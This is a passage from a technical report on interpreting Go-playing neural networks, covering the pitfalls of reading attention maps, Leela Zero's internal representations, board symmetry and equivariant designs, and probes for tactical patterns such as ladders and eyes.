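They also rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1, which makes the pictures easier to see but hides how strongly a head prefers the red points. Suppose that the rescaling turns the smallest weight into 0 and the largest into 1, as is common, and that a board has 60 living white stones. In one case, each stone gets 0.35 percent of the attention and every other point gets 0.26 percent. The stones then receive 21 percent in total, slightly more than the 17 percent they would get if the head attended equally to every point. In another case, each stone gets 1.6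 percent and every other point gets 0.01 percent, so the stones receive 96 percent in total. Both maps would show 60 bright red stones on a blank board. Printing the largest weight and the total on the highlighted stones next to each map would distinguish the two cases.

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

Even a map with exact weights leaves out what the head moves, which depends on the value vectors and the output matrix. If A is the attention weight, v the value vector and W the output matrix, then point j contributes

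Aᵢⱼ · W vⱼ

to the update of point i. The map shows only A.

This invented example uses two points, a white stone on D10 and an empty point at K4. To keep the arithmetic short, each value vector has two numbers, and the head writes a single number to the query point's token. The output matrix therefore has two entries, 0.02 and 1.

| | White stone on D10 | Empty point at K4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.05 |
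| Value vector | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| After the output matrix | 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Contribution to the query point | 0.60 × 0.06 = 0.036 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 |

D10 would be the reddest point on the map and K4 would hardly be visible, but K4 changes the token more than five times as much. Later layers can also change how much each point matters. If the policy doesn't depend on the number that this head writes, neither point affects the choice of move through this head. A head may also put a large weight on an uninformative point because its weights must add up to one, even when it has no useful information to pass on.

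The colours can also mislead because the tokens already contain information that earlier heads added. A head in ResTNet's seventh block that attends to a black stone may be collecting information about a group across the board, which a head in the fourth block added to that stone's token. The survey *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) also describes attention patterns across transformers generally as harder to interpret in deeper layers, where the representations are more abstract.

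### Heads outside the chosen examples

No one has published a study of what a Go head does over a large and varied set of positions, but such work exists for language models. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads across a broad range of text, and apply it to the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. They conclude that what a head does over all the data rarely matches what its behavior on a narrow task suggests.

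One of the heads Luger and colleagues studied was already known from research on how the model tracks the length of a line of text. It attends from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, they found two further behaviours. When the model splits a long word into pieces, the head attends from a later piece to an earlier one. It also attends from the end of a year to its beginning, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours formed separate clusters, which suggests that the head has three unrelated functions, only one of which a researcher would find by studying line breaks alone.

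Even the description of the years was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues put one year after another into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of what the queries and keys responded to had revealed that limit.

Another head seemed to connect places and people, but the examples followed no obvious rule. Luger and colleagues guessed that it attends to the item that does not belong. They tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one of them was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. The guess also explained a puzzling case in a text about Zambia, where the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87.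 An earlier head had written information about Zambia to that "a" token. When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08.

The rule still did not account for everything the head did, despite the 98 percent result on purpose-built sentences. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from the same region.

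The same caution applies to ladder maps. ResTNet's head may attend to distant friendly stones on ladder boards and do something unrelated during the opening. It could also follow an order of priority, attending to one kind of point when it is present and to another kind when it is not. A head can do this by giving the first kind higher scores, and a single board would then show only half of the rule. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, though they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. If a Go network divided life and death among four heads, a player might not recognise anything in any of the four maps.

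These results come from a language model, and heads in Go networks may be more or less specialized. But ResTNet has only twelve heads for the whole game, which is a reason to expect some of them to have several functions.

### From a picture to a claim about function

Measuring a head's attention over many positions is the most obvious improvement on inspecting individual maps. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an online strategy game in which players search a partly hidden map for the opponent's general. One head seemed to show the network's prediction of the general's location. The researchers compared the peak of its attention with the general's true location at every turn of 2,048 games, 1.5 million turns in all. They separated turns before and after the player had first seen the general, because locating a general already seen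 requires no prediction. The head ranked first among the network's 56 heads in average attention on the correct part of the map. Most of the others had no clear meaning, and many seemed to change function after events such as the first contact with an enemy.

The same method would work for the map of living stones. A researcher could measure, over thousands of finished games, how much attention each of the twelve heads gives to white stones that survive and to white stones that die. Comparing only stones with equal numbers of liberties would rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that attention depends on the number of liberties.

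A count should also separate a head's response to the position from its fixed habits. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found that most heads in their chess networks specialise in the moves of one kind of piece. A bishop head, for example, attends to the squares a bishop could reach from the query square, even after that piece has left the board. Someone who saw only a position with a bishop on the query square might conclude that the head was analysing the bishop's attack. *Chessformer* (2026) measures how closely a head's rows of attention weights correlate within a position and between positions. If a Go head's row for D4 hardly changes from one board to the next, its map shows geometry and little about the stones. Subtracting the head's average map over many boards would leave the part that depends on the position.

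Matched boards provide stronger evidence because they differ in only one way. In *Comparative Analysis of Convolutional and Transformer Architectures in Go Policy Networks*, a student report from the University of Warsaw, Hanke and Grotkowski removed one stone from each of 100 random positions and measured how far from it the policy's probabilities changed. They had trained a convolutional network and a transformer, each with about 60 million parameters, on the same human games. The average distance, weighted by the size of each change, was 7.23 for the convolutional network and 7.77 for the transformer. A much stronger KataGo network, also convolutional, had the largest average, 8.72. A policy's reaction to distant stones therefore does not prove that attention is responsible. The experiment also tested only whole networks, so it does not show what any individual head does.

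Saliency maps mark the input points where a small change would alter the output most. In *Visualization of Neural Network Inference in the Game of Go*, Mandai and Kaneko (2018) found that these maps can locate points with a strong influence on a network's predictions. A saliency map connects the board to the chosen move, but it doesn't show which component of the network makes that connection. Attention maps show a single component, but not how it affects the move.

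Kadem and Zheng treat attention maps as hypotheses that researchers must validate with methods such as ablation. For ResTNet's ladder map, an experimenter would block information from the distant black stone to the green point in that head alone, then check whether the policy's probability for the escape move falls. It should fall on boards where the escape depends on the stone and stay about the same on other boards. The Generals.io researchers did not run this kind of test, and they state that their counts do not establish a causal role for the head.

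Much of this work could start now, since the project page of Ju and colleagues has a section for downloading their models. KataGo's networks can also be downloaded, but its training page has no attention maps, and no one appears to have catalogued its transformers' heads yet. Because ResTNet learned from human games and KataGo from self-play, comparing them could show whether heads for living stones or ladders appear under both kinds of training. *Imitating Human Go Players via Vision Transformer*, by Hsieh, Kao and Yuan, describes another candidate, a transformer trained on games from the KGS Go server to play like a human.

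## Where networks store whole-board facts, and whether they learn the board's symmetry

Training does not guarantee that the token at D4 contains information about D4, though anyone who reads an attention map assumes it does. A network could rearrange the board internally as long as its last layers put the moves back in the right places. Some facts, such as who is winning or whether it is time to pass, don't belong to any point, but the network still has to store them somewhere on its 19 by 19 grids.

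The best evidence on both questions comes from a network without attention. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studies Leela Zero, an open-source program that copies AlphaGo Zero's design almost exactly. Its largest network has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and about 47 million parameters. Unlike KataGo's input, Leela Zero's does not include information about liberties or ladders.

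### Reading the policy early

The last part of Leela Zero's policy network, the policy head, turns the channels from the final block into a score for each move. Du applied this head to the channels after each earlier block, as if the network ended there. Researchers call this technique the logit lens because "logit" is the usual name for a score that goes into a softmax.

The policy head learned its weights from the final block's output alone. If block 10 kept information about D4 at some other point, or in other channels, the head would turn it into nonsense. Instead, the position was recognisable even after the first block. In the two positions that Du shows, the highest-scoring points at layer 10 were already more or less the moves that the finished policy preferred. To measure the gap over 50 positions from real games, Du used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

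Σ p log(p / q),

which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are equal and grows as they diverge. The early outputs were noisy and did not come close to the final policy until after layer 30.

Successive blocks refine information but mostly keep it at the same board point and in the same channel. Some channels, however, keep one role for many layers and then take on another. The rectifier after each block makes this easy, because a block can erase a channel by adding a large negative number to it, and the rectifier then sets the negative result to zero.

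The rectifier also makes Leela Zero's individual channels meaningful in a way that the individual numbers in a transformer's token vector may not be. It acts on each channel separately, so mixing the channels beforehand would change the result. A transformer's residual stream has no such step, so rotating all the token vectors in the same way and adjusting the matrices that read and write them would leave the outputs unchanged. In a transformer for Go, a fact such as "this stone is safe" may therefore correspond to a weighted combination of many numbers, which a probe could find but a picture of one channel would not show.

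Leela Zero's policy head is simple enough to understand from its weights. It first combines the 256 channels at each point into two numbers. A second layer then connects the resulting 722 numbers to the 362 outputs. That layer has more than 261,000 weights, but Du found that the score of a move at any point comes almost entirely from the two numbers for that point. The channels that raise these numbers highlight good moves, and the channels that lower them mark illegal ones.

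Channel 166 makes the largest positive contribution to one of the grids. From the first block on, it is active only at empty points, and its values resemble the final policy. Du rescaled the channel at each layer to match the policy as closely as possible. To check that rescaling alone did not produce the resemblance, Du did the same with the average of all channels.

### Passing and the top edge

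A pass does not correspond to a point on the board. The pass output has 722 weights, one for each number in the two grids, and the largest apply to the top row of one grid. The entries in that grid are shifted down one row, which leaves the top row free and pushes the bottom row of the board off the grid. The other grid is not shifted, so the network can still represent moves on the bottom row. Channel 24, the largest positive contributor to the shifted grid, looks like channel 166 moved down one row.

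A convolution can do this, even though it uses the same weights at every point, because of how it handles the edge of the board. When a 3x3 window extends past the edge, the network fills the missing points with zeros. Suppose a filter copies the value from the point above. Given a channel that resembles the policy, it moves everything down one row and leaves zeros in the top row. Given a channel full of ones, it returns zeros in the top row and ones everywhere else, so later layers can treat the top row differently. These examples are constructed, but a trained network could use the same method.

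Networks seem to detect the edge of the board without much help. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained networks to predict professional players' moves and gave them an extra input channel that marked the area beyond the board. A medium-sized network predicted 36.77 percent of moves correctly with this channel and 36.81 percent without it.

AlphaGo Zero's input marks the player to move with a grid of ones for Black or zeros for White. Only the grid of ones contrasts with the zeros beyond the board's edge, so the edge was easier to detect when Black was to move. Leela Zero's developers added a second grid with the values reversed to remove this advantage.

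Players use the edge less than the rest of the board in most games, so storing information about passing there causes little interference. Du notes that storing it in the corners would cause even less, and cannot explain why the network does not do so. It is also unknown how the network computes whether passing is a good move.

Leela Zero probably stores the pass information along the top edge because its policy head has a separate weight for every point, which allows training to place that information anywhere on the board. The supplementary note on AlphaZeroGP, a program for several board games, describes a head that first pools one channel over the whole board and computes the pass score from the result. Pooling treats all points alike, so nothing in this head favors the top row.

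KataGo also avoids output heads that depend on board size. Its 2020 network trained on boards from 7x7 to 19x19 and still played at a high level on boards with more than 20 or 30 lines. Leela Zero's arrangement is therefore unlikely to appear in KataGo.

### Checkerboards and a map of territory

Leela Zero's value head combines the 256 channels into a single 19 by 19 grid. A layer of weights turns this grid into 256 numbers, and a weighted sum of those numbers gives the value. Only 55 of the 256 matter, because the weights of the other 201 are almost zero. Of the 55, 6 raise the value and 49 lower it. Du traced these 55 numbers back to the grid and found that the weights formed checkerboard-like patterns. Evidence that the player to move is winning lies on one set of points, and evidence for the opponent lies on a similar set one column over.

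Convolutional networks that generate images often produce checkerboard patterns, which researchers have attributed to steps that resize the grid. Leela Zero has no such steps, and Du knows of no earlier case of checkerboards in a network without them. A rectifier in the value head may explain part of the pattern. Because it removes negative numbers, a point cannot use a positive number for "winning" and a negative one for "losing", so using separate points for the two is a natural solution. This does not explain why the two kinds of point alternate so regularly.

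David Wu found a more intuitive arrangement in an earlier, smaller network, which he had trained only to predict human players' next moves. In a comment on Du's study, he describes a channel that a Go player would recognise as a map of predicted territory, although the network had never received the result or score of a game. This channel fed into a global pooling layer, and averaging such a map over the whole board gives a rough measure of who is ahead. Wu thinks this helps explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from using one shared body for policy and value, because learning to predict moves already produces much of what a value network needs.

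A territory map stores a whole-board fact as many local facts, so an attention head could read it by averaging over all points, as a pooling layer does. But a transformer could also write the result into the tokens of a few rarely used points, as Leela Zero does with passing. Any head could then read it there in one step. On an attention map, this would look like strong attention to some empty points on the edge, and a Go player might look for a tactical reason that doesn't exist.

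An experimenter could test for this by replacing the tokens at those points with tokens from another game, in which the same points are also empty but the other player is winning. If the value changes a lot, the tokens contain more than local information. One reader of Du's study suggested giving the network some space outside the board, so that it would not have to store such information among the stones. In a transformer, this space could be an extra token that belongs to no point.

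### Eight versions of every position

A Go board looks the same after a rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and after a reflection across either midline or either diagonal. Counting the unchanged board, this makes eight symmetries. The rules of Go do not mention directions, so all eight versions of a position are equally good for the player to move. If D3 is the best move in a position on a 19×19 board, the best moves in the other seven versions are Q3, D17, Q17, C4, R4, C16 and R16.

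A function f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks*, who mention Go boards as an example of data with this kind of symmetry, write the condition as

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T transforms the input and T′ the output. For the probabilities of the 361 board moves, T and T′ are the same rotation or reflection. The value and the probability of passing should not change at all. This special case, in which T′ does nothing, is called invariance.

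Ordinary convolutional networks do not have these properties automatically. If a filter copies the value from the point above, there is no matching filter that copies from the left unless training creates one. Leela Zero, for instance, has separate mechanisms for ladders in different directions. It also breaks the symmetry by storing pass information at the top edge, even after the board is rotated 180 degrees.

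Storing information in a checkerboard pattern, by contrast, is at least compatible with the board's symmetry. Every symmetry of a 19x19 board preserves each point's distance from the centre, counted in steps along the lines. Points at an even distance therefore stay at an even distance, and a perfect checkerboard looks the same under all eight symmetries. (On an 8x8 board, a left-right reflection would swap its two colours.) The value head's patterns are only roughly checkerboards.

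Du used the asymmetry to predict a mistake. The top row of the shifted grid contributes to the pass score, and so, weakly, does the other grid, which resembles the policy. Within that other grid, the third row from the bottom contributes the most. A position whose best moves lie on that row should therefore raise the probability of passing, and rotating the board should remove the effect. Du made up such a position and ran the network on four rotated copies. The probabilities of the board moves looked nearly the same on all four, but the pass probability was two to three times as high on the copy where Du had predicted an increase as on the others.

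This is good evidence because Du derived the prediction from the weights before running the test, and few other theories would have predicted an effect from that particular copy. The effect is modest. When the probability of passing is small, an increase of only about 0.7 to 1.1 in the pass score doubles or triples that probability, and passing may still be far too unlikely to matter in play. The test confirms the role of the third row, but the evidence for the top row's role is still only the weights of the policy head. An experimenter could test the top row directly by copying its values from a finished game into one that has just begun and checking whether the network becomes more likely to pass.

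### What symmetry requires of attention heads

For a symmetry g, let P be the 361 × 361 matrix that reorders the points in the same way. One attention head is equivariant if its matrix of attention weights A satisfies

A(gx) = P A(x) Pᵀ

for every position x. Suppose that D4 gives B2 a weight of 0.3, and that g is the left-right reflection, which moves D4 to Q4 and B2 to S2. On the reflected board, Q4 must then give S2 a weight of 0.3.

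A head without position encoding meets this condition trivially, because it has no information about the board's geometry. Reordering the tokens by any permutation matrix P turns the scores QKᵀ into P QKᵀ Pᵀ.

Adding a table of biases for all offsets introduces geometry and puts the symmetry at risk. If B is the matrix of biases for all pairs of points, the head also needs

P B Pᵀ = B.

Offsets that the eight symmetries turn into one another must therefore have the same bias. For example, the offset one line down and one to the left has the same bias as the offset one line up and one to the right. The 1,369 entries of a full-size table would have only 190 different values. Such a head can favour a diagonal direction only if it favours all four equally.

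A head that always attends to the lower left is not equivariant. If the board is rotated a quarter turn clockwise, a ladder that ran to the lower left now runs to the upper left, but the head still attends to the lower left. An equivariant head can follow a single diagonal if it takes the direction from the stones, as the encoding of Shaw and colleagues allows. After the rotation, the earlier layers would have to write "upper left" into the query, and the vectors for the offsets would have to match.

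Heads with fixed directions can also be equivariant as a set if they exchange roles. With the heads numbered by h, the condition becomes

A_g(h)(gx) = P A_h(x) Pᵀ,

where g(h) is the head that takes over the role of head h on the transformed board. For four heads that each follow one diagonal direction, the exchanges are as follows.

| Change to the board | Lower-left head's role goes to | Upper-left head's role goes to | Upper-right head's role goes to | Lower-right head's role goes to |
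|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn clockwise | upper left | upper right | lower right | lower left |
| Half turn | upper right | lower right | lower left | upper left |
| Left-right reflection | lower right | upper right | upper left | lower left |
| Reflection across the diagonal from lower left to upper right | lower left | lower right | upper right | upper left |

The exchange must include what the heads write into the token. If all four heads use the same value and output matrices, their sum is equivariant but does not record which direction the information came from. If each head writes to its own part of the token, those parts must also change places, and later layers must account for the exchange.

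Some patterns need more than four heads. The board's symmetries turn the offset "two lines down and one to the left" into eight different offsets, so covering them all takes eight heads if each favors one fixed offset. ResTNet has four heads per block, which is enough for the four diagonals but would leave none in that block for anything else.

Relative position encodings do not guarantee that a network respects the board's eight symmetries. They make a head's positional preferences the same wherever the query point is. Go has that property only approximately, because a shape near the edge plays differently from the same shape in the centre. The eight symmetries hold exactly, but neither a free table of offsets nor rotary encoding enforces them. For example, if a rotary head's query and key arrows start 60 degrees apart and its score therefore peaks three lines to the right, the left-right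 reflected board would need a peak three lines to the left. Absolute encodings guarantee neither the eight symmetries nor the same positional preferences at every query point.

A researcher could measure how close a trained transformer comes to symmetry by running it on many positions and on versions transformed by each of the seven symmetries that change the board. They would then rotate or reflect the attention weights from the transformed positions back and compare each head's weights with the original weights of every head in the same block. If a head matches itself under every symmetry, it is equivariant on its own. If it matches a different head for each symmetry, as in the table, the heads exchange roles. If it matches none, the block may have spread the roles over several heads, or it may not treat the board symmetrically. No one seems to have published this comparison for a Go network.

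The result would matter for ResTNet's ladder map, which shows one head on one board. After a rotation, the same head might still attend to the distant stone, or a different head might. The result would also matter for ablation experiments, because an average over all ladders can understate the importance of a head that handles only one direction. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of the right move by 40 percentage points for ladders in one direction and has no effect for the other three. In a test set with equal numbers of all four, the average drop would be only 10 points.

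### Making a Go network symmetric

The simplest remedy is to train on rotated and reflected boards. Silver and colleagues did this for AlphaGo Zero, and during search they also showed the network each new position in a random orientation. Training on all eight versions of every position takes eight times as long per pass through the data. Clark and Storkey needed four days to train their best network for ten passes and estimated that training on all eight versions would take almost a month. Choosing one random orientation each time a position comes up avoids the extra training time, but the network then sees each version less often.

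This method encourages symmetric outputs without constraining the network's internal computation. Leela Zero's behaviour on the four rotated boards is what one would expect from this method. Its probabilities for board moves, which matter in almost every training position, are nearly identical, while its probability of passing, which rarely matters, shows a visible error.

Averaging makes the outputs exactly equivariant, whatever the network has learned. The program runs the network on all eight versions of a position, rotates or reflects each set of move probabilities back, and takes the mean:

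f̄(x) = ⅛ Σ g⁻¹ f(gx).

Rotating the original board only changes the order of the eight evaluations in the sum, so the result rotates with the board. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a program that does this, trained on 53,000 professional games. The paper reports that using eight evaluations helped in the opening, because games can start in different corners. This method requires eight evaluations instead of one, and each still goes through the same asymmetric network.

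Exact symmetry is a drawback for predicting human moves. On an empty board, an equivariant policy must give the same probability to all equivalent points, so it can give at most 25 percent to D4 and 12.5 percent to D3. But many players open in the upper right corner by custom. A network can predict their moves better by learning this habit, even though the choice of corner doesn't affect the strength of the move.

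Clark and Storkey built the symmetry into the weights instead. They required each convolutional filter to be unchanged by all eight symmetries, so the weight for the left neighbour had to equal the weights for the right, upper and lower neighbours. A 5x5 filter has six different weights under this constraint rather than 25. They tied the weights of the last, fully connected layer in a similar way and estimated that the whole network had about an eighth as many parameters.

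To measure how much each design choice contributed, they retrained the medium-sized network without each one in turn. Removing the tied weights lowered accuracy the most, from 36.77 to 34.95 percent. Removing information about liberties caused the second-largest drop, to 35.65 percent. With about 1.3 million test positions, sampling error cannot explain these differences, though each figure comes from only one training run. The experiment also does not show whether tying weights works better than training on rotated boards, because the network without tied weights was not trained on them.

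Symmetric filters severely restrict a network that has to read ladders, because they respond in the same way to a stone on the left and a stone on the right. However many such layers the network has, no channel can mark only stones that would flee to the lower left, because it must also mark their mirror images, which would flee to the lower right. Clark and Storkey observed that some filters became symmetric even in a network without tied weights, but others did not, which suggests that asymmetric filters are useful too.

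Carroll and Beel (2020), in *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games*, avoid the restriction by letting channels exchange roles. For a left-right reflection g, they divide the channels into two slices, X₁ and X₂, and replace each layer f with

f′(X₁, X₂) = ( f(X₁, X₂), g f(gX₂, gX₁) ).

The first slice of the output comes from the layer as usual. For the second, the network reflects both input slices, swaps them, applies the same layer and reflects the result back. One slice can now mark stones escaping to the left and the other stones escaping to the right. Reflecting the board reflects both slices and swaps them. The network adds the slices at the end, so the output is equivariant.

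The same construction works for any layer, so it could also apply to attention. Heads in different slices would share their weights and swap roles exactly as in the table of diagonals. This would also make the network easier to interpret, because a researcher who found a ladder mechanism for one direction would know where to find the others.

Carroll and Beel tested their method on checkers, using nearly a million positions from 22,000 tournament games. Across a wide range of sizes, the equivariant networks predicted moves better than ordinary networks with a similar number of weights. But checkers is a poor test of whole-board symmetry. Its pieces stand only on the dark squares of an 8x8 board, and a left-right reflection moves them all to light squares, which are never used. The data therefore never included the reflected version of any position. The equivariant networks' advantage more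 likely came from small patterns whose mirror images occur in the same game, such as captures to the left and to the right.

On a Go board, every reflection of a possible position is also possible, so the method should help more there. Carroll and Beel expect a significant improvement but leave Go to future work. Covering all eight symmetries would take eight slices, and the number of operations per layer grows in proportion to the number of symmetries. Blair's *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks* describes a Go network built on a related principle. It is an array of many identical small networks that share weights according to a scheme from particle physics, and it learned to evaluate positions through self-play.

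## Which tactical patterns can be read from a network

A network can treat all eight rotations and reflections of a board alike and still contain no information about eyes or ladders. A probe can test for one such pattern at a time, but it needs thousands of labeled boards. Researchers can get the labels from a rule that a computer checks on each board or from players' written comments on the position. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used both kinds of label to probe two convolutional Go networks.

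### Players' comments and simple rules

The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service whose volunteers reviewed the games of lower-rated players until 2016. Its name is unrelated to the ladder tactic. Tomlin and colleagues took 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments, typically 14 words long. They chose the 30 most common Go terms and recorded which ones each comment contained. As a control, they did the same for 60 ordinary words, such as "the" and "question".

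They also wrote rules for four patterns.

| Pattern | Rule |
|---|---|
| Wall | Four or more stones of one colour in an unbroken row or column |
| Eye | Connected empty points that stones of one colour completely surround |
| Cut | A move that stops the opponent from joining two groups next turn and has at least two liberties |
| Ladder | A move on the last liberty of one's own group that leaves the group with exactly two |

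One of the networks had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played like a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero. For each label, Tomlin and colleagues trained a separate probe on every layer, and one more on the raw board. Each probe was a logistic regression,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h contains the network's values at that layer, and w and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. The score for a probe is the chance that it gives a higher p to a random board with the label than to a random board without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The table shows the best layer for each label.

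| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four patterns | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average of the 30 Go terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (an attack on a stone that approaches a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" (a threat to capture next move) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "Up" | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| "Opponents" (a control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

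The low scores for Go terms are due more to the comments than to the networks. Reviewers discuss things that never happened in the game, and they rarely mention an eye that both players can see. Eyes, cuts and walls appear in both sets of labels, and the same networks score much higher on them when the labels come from a rule rather than from comments.

A high score can also mislead. In ELF OpenGo, only "pincer" scored higher than the control word "opponents". Tomlin and colleagues suspect that such control words correlate with certain Go concepts. The stage of the game could also help the probes. The three highest-scoring Go terms in the imitation network, "pincer", "joseki" (a standard corner sequence) and "fuseki" (the opening), all belong mainly to the early game, so a probe that only estimated the number of stones on the board would do fairly well on them. Still, Go terms were on average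 clearly easier to predict than control words. They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy, so training had added relevant information.

Probes for the four patterns also did best in early layers, while those for Go terms did best in the middle or later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the comments describe more abstract ideas, which a network needs more layers to compute. Another possible explanation is that reviewers write about what matters for the next move, and layers near the output contain more of that information. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the best layer may do only slightly better than the layers next to it.

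Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns in both networks. They were easier to read from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, which often misplayed them. This is a little surprising because the imitation network's input sorts stones by their number of liberties. ELF OpenGo's input instead includes recent board positions, which show the recent moves of a ladder in progress.

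But the rule for ladders hardly tests whether a network can read a ladder to its end. In the example from the beginning of this report, White flees from D4 in the lower left corner. After Black's first move, White C4 fills the group's last liberty and creates two new ones, so the rule marks it as a ladder move whether or not White has a ladder breaker on B2. The boards with and without the breaker get different labels only at move 6, when the fleeing group reaches B2. The rule identifies groups that can run one more step, and even this local fact was harder to read from the network than a wall or an eye.

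### ResTNet's ladder probe

Ju and colleagues tested their two 19x19 networks, the purely convolutional one and the mixed one, for information about whether the fleeing group in a ladder escapes. An adversarial program can produce ring-shaped groups on demand, but there is no such source of ladders, so they collected 1,655,000 from games on the Tygem server (1,665,000 according to their appendix). The group escapes in half of them. They kept one ladder per game, so many of the ladders must come from games outside the million used to train the networks.

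They then attached a new output, the ladder head, to each network and trained only this head to produce 1 if the group escapes and −1 if it does not. They tested it on 166,500 other ladders. An output above 0.5 counted as a prediction of escape, and one below −0.5 as a prediction of capture. Anything in between counted as "unknown" and therefore as wrong. The head was right on 59.15 percent of the ladders with the convolutional network and on 80.01 percent with the mixed one. Sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points.

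The rule for unknowns makes it invalid to compare 59.15 percent with a coin toss, as four hypothetical heads show. The figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the convolutional network contains almost nothing about ladders.

| Imaginary head | Score under this rule | Score if only the sign counts |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Outputs a random number between −1 and 1 | 25% | 50% |
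| Outputs 0.4 for every escape and −0.4 for every capture | 0% | 100% |
| Outputs 1 for every escape and −1 for every capture | 100% | 100% |

The score thus depends on both knowledge and confidence. As a rough illustration, suppose each head is well calibrated and outputs 2p − 1 for a group with probability p of escaping. Training on squared error encourages this, though Ju and colleagues do not say which error measure they used. An output above 0.5 then means that p is above 75 percent. The head's definite answers are therefore right at least three quarters of the time, while its undecided ones lean the right way between half and three quarters of the time.

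If at least 75 percent of the convolutional network's definite answers are correct, then definite answers make up at most 59.15 / 0.75 ≈ 79 percent of all its answers, and at least 21 percent are undecided. At least half of the undecided answers lean the right way. Counting only the sign, the network's accuracy would be between about 70 and 90 percent. The same reasoning gives about 80 to 95 percent for the mixed network. The extremes are unlikely, and the mixed network probably contains more usable information about ladders. But the real gap could be much smaller than 21 points, and the convolutional network is almost certainly more accurate than its score indicates. The paper doesn't report each network's share of undecided answers, which would resolve most of this uncertainty.

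### What a probe can work out for itself

Ju and colleagues argue that the ladder head could not recognise ladders if the frozen network had not already learned about them. This argument holds only if the head is too simple to learn the task alone, and they do not describe its size. The network passes the head 256 channels of 361 values each, or 92,416 numbers. Even a single weighted sum of these would have 92,416 adjustable weights, and the head was trained on more than 1.6 million ladders.

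Such a head could rely on simple cues. For example, groups probably escape more often when their own side has stones in the corner ahead of them, and a probe can count those stones without using the network. Training the same head on the raw board and on an untrained network would show how well such cues predict the outcome. A stricter test would use pairs of boards that differ only in the position of the ladder breaker, moved by one line so that the outcome changes.

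Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, included a control of this kind when they probed a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex on a 9x9 board. They studied nine patterns, such as the bridge, which is two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the stones by filling the other. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards. The boards without the pattern had the same pieces, but the pieces that formed the pattern were scattered at random.

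For the control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way. Each scrambled board keeps all the original information, but its shapes mean nothing in Hex. They trained a second set of probes on the network's response to these boards and subtracted their accuracy from that of the ordinary probes. They call the difference selectivity, after an idea by Hewitt and Liang. If a probe does equally well on scrambled boards, little of its accuracy comes from what the network has learned about Hex.

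Without the control, ladders, which also exist in Hex, would have looked like one of the network's best-represented concepts. The probes detected the two ladder patterns easily, but selectivity was low. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is because the patterns occur along the edges and can therefore take fewer forms, which makes them easy for a probe to learn on any board.

A probe can also fail because it is too weak or because its labels don't match the categories the network uses. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for black and white discs had high error rates, but more complex probes succeeded. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a sceptic could take the linear probes' errors to mean that the model had not learned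 to represent the board.

Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that linear probes work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". If "mine" is 1 and "yours" is −1, and Black to move is 1 and White to move is −1, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is 1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot multiply them together. A Go probe for "Black's group escapes" could fail for the same reason in a network that distinguishes the current player's stones from the opponent's, as AlphaGo Zero's input does.

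Labels can also be too narrow. *Fork around and find out*, a series of posts about a chess transformer, at first described one attention head as a detector of knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Causal tests seemed to support this. Probes with more carefully chosen labels then showed that the head grades knight moves by how threatening they are, with forks at the top of the scale, and mainly suppresses the pointless ones.

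### Concepts that a network contains but does not always use

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the Hex program acts on the patterns they had found with probes. For each useful pattern, such as the bridge, they built 100 boards on which the opponent attacks the pattern and the program loses unless it replies correctly. By the end of training, the program could use all of these patterns to win.

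Probes detected dead and captured cells less well than the other patterns. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, because that player can answer any intrusion by making it dead. Playing in either kind is useless, but the program still did so in 25 percent of the tests.

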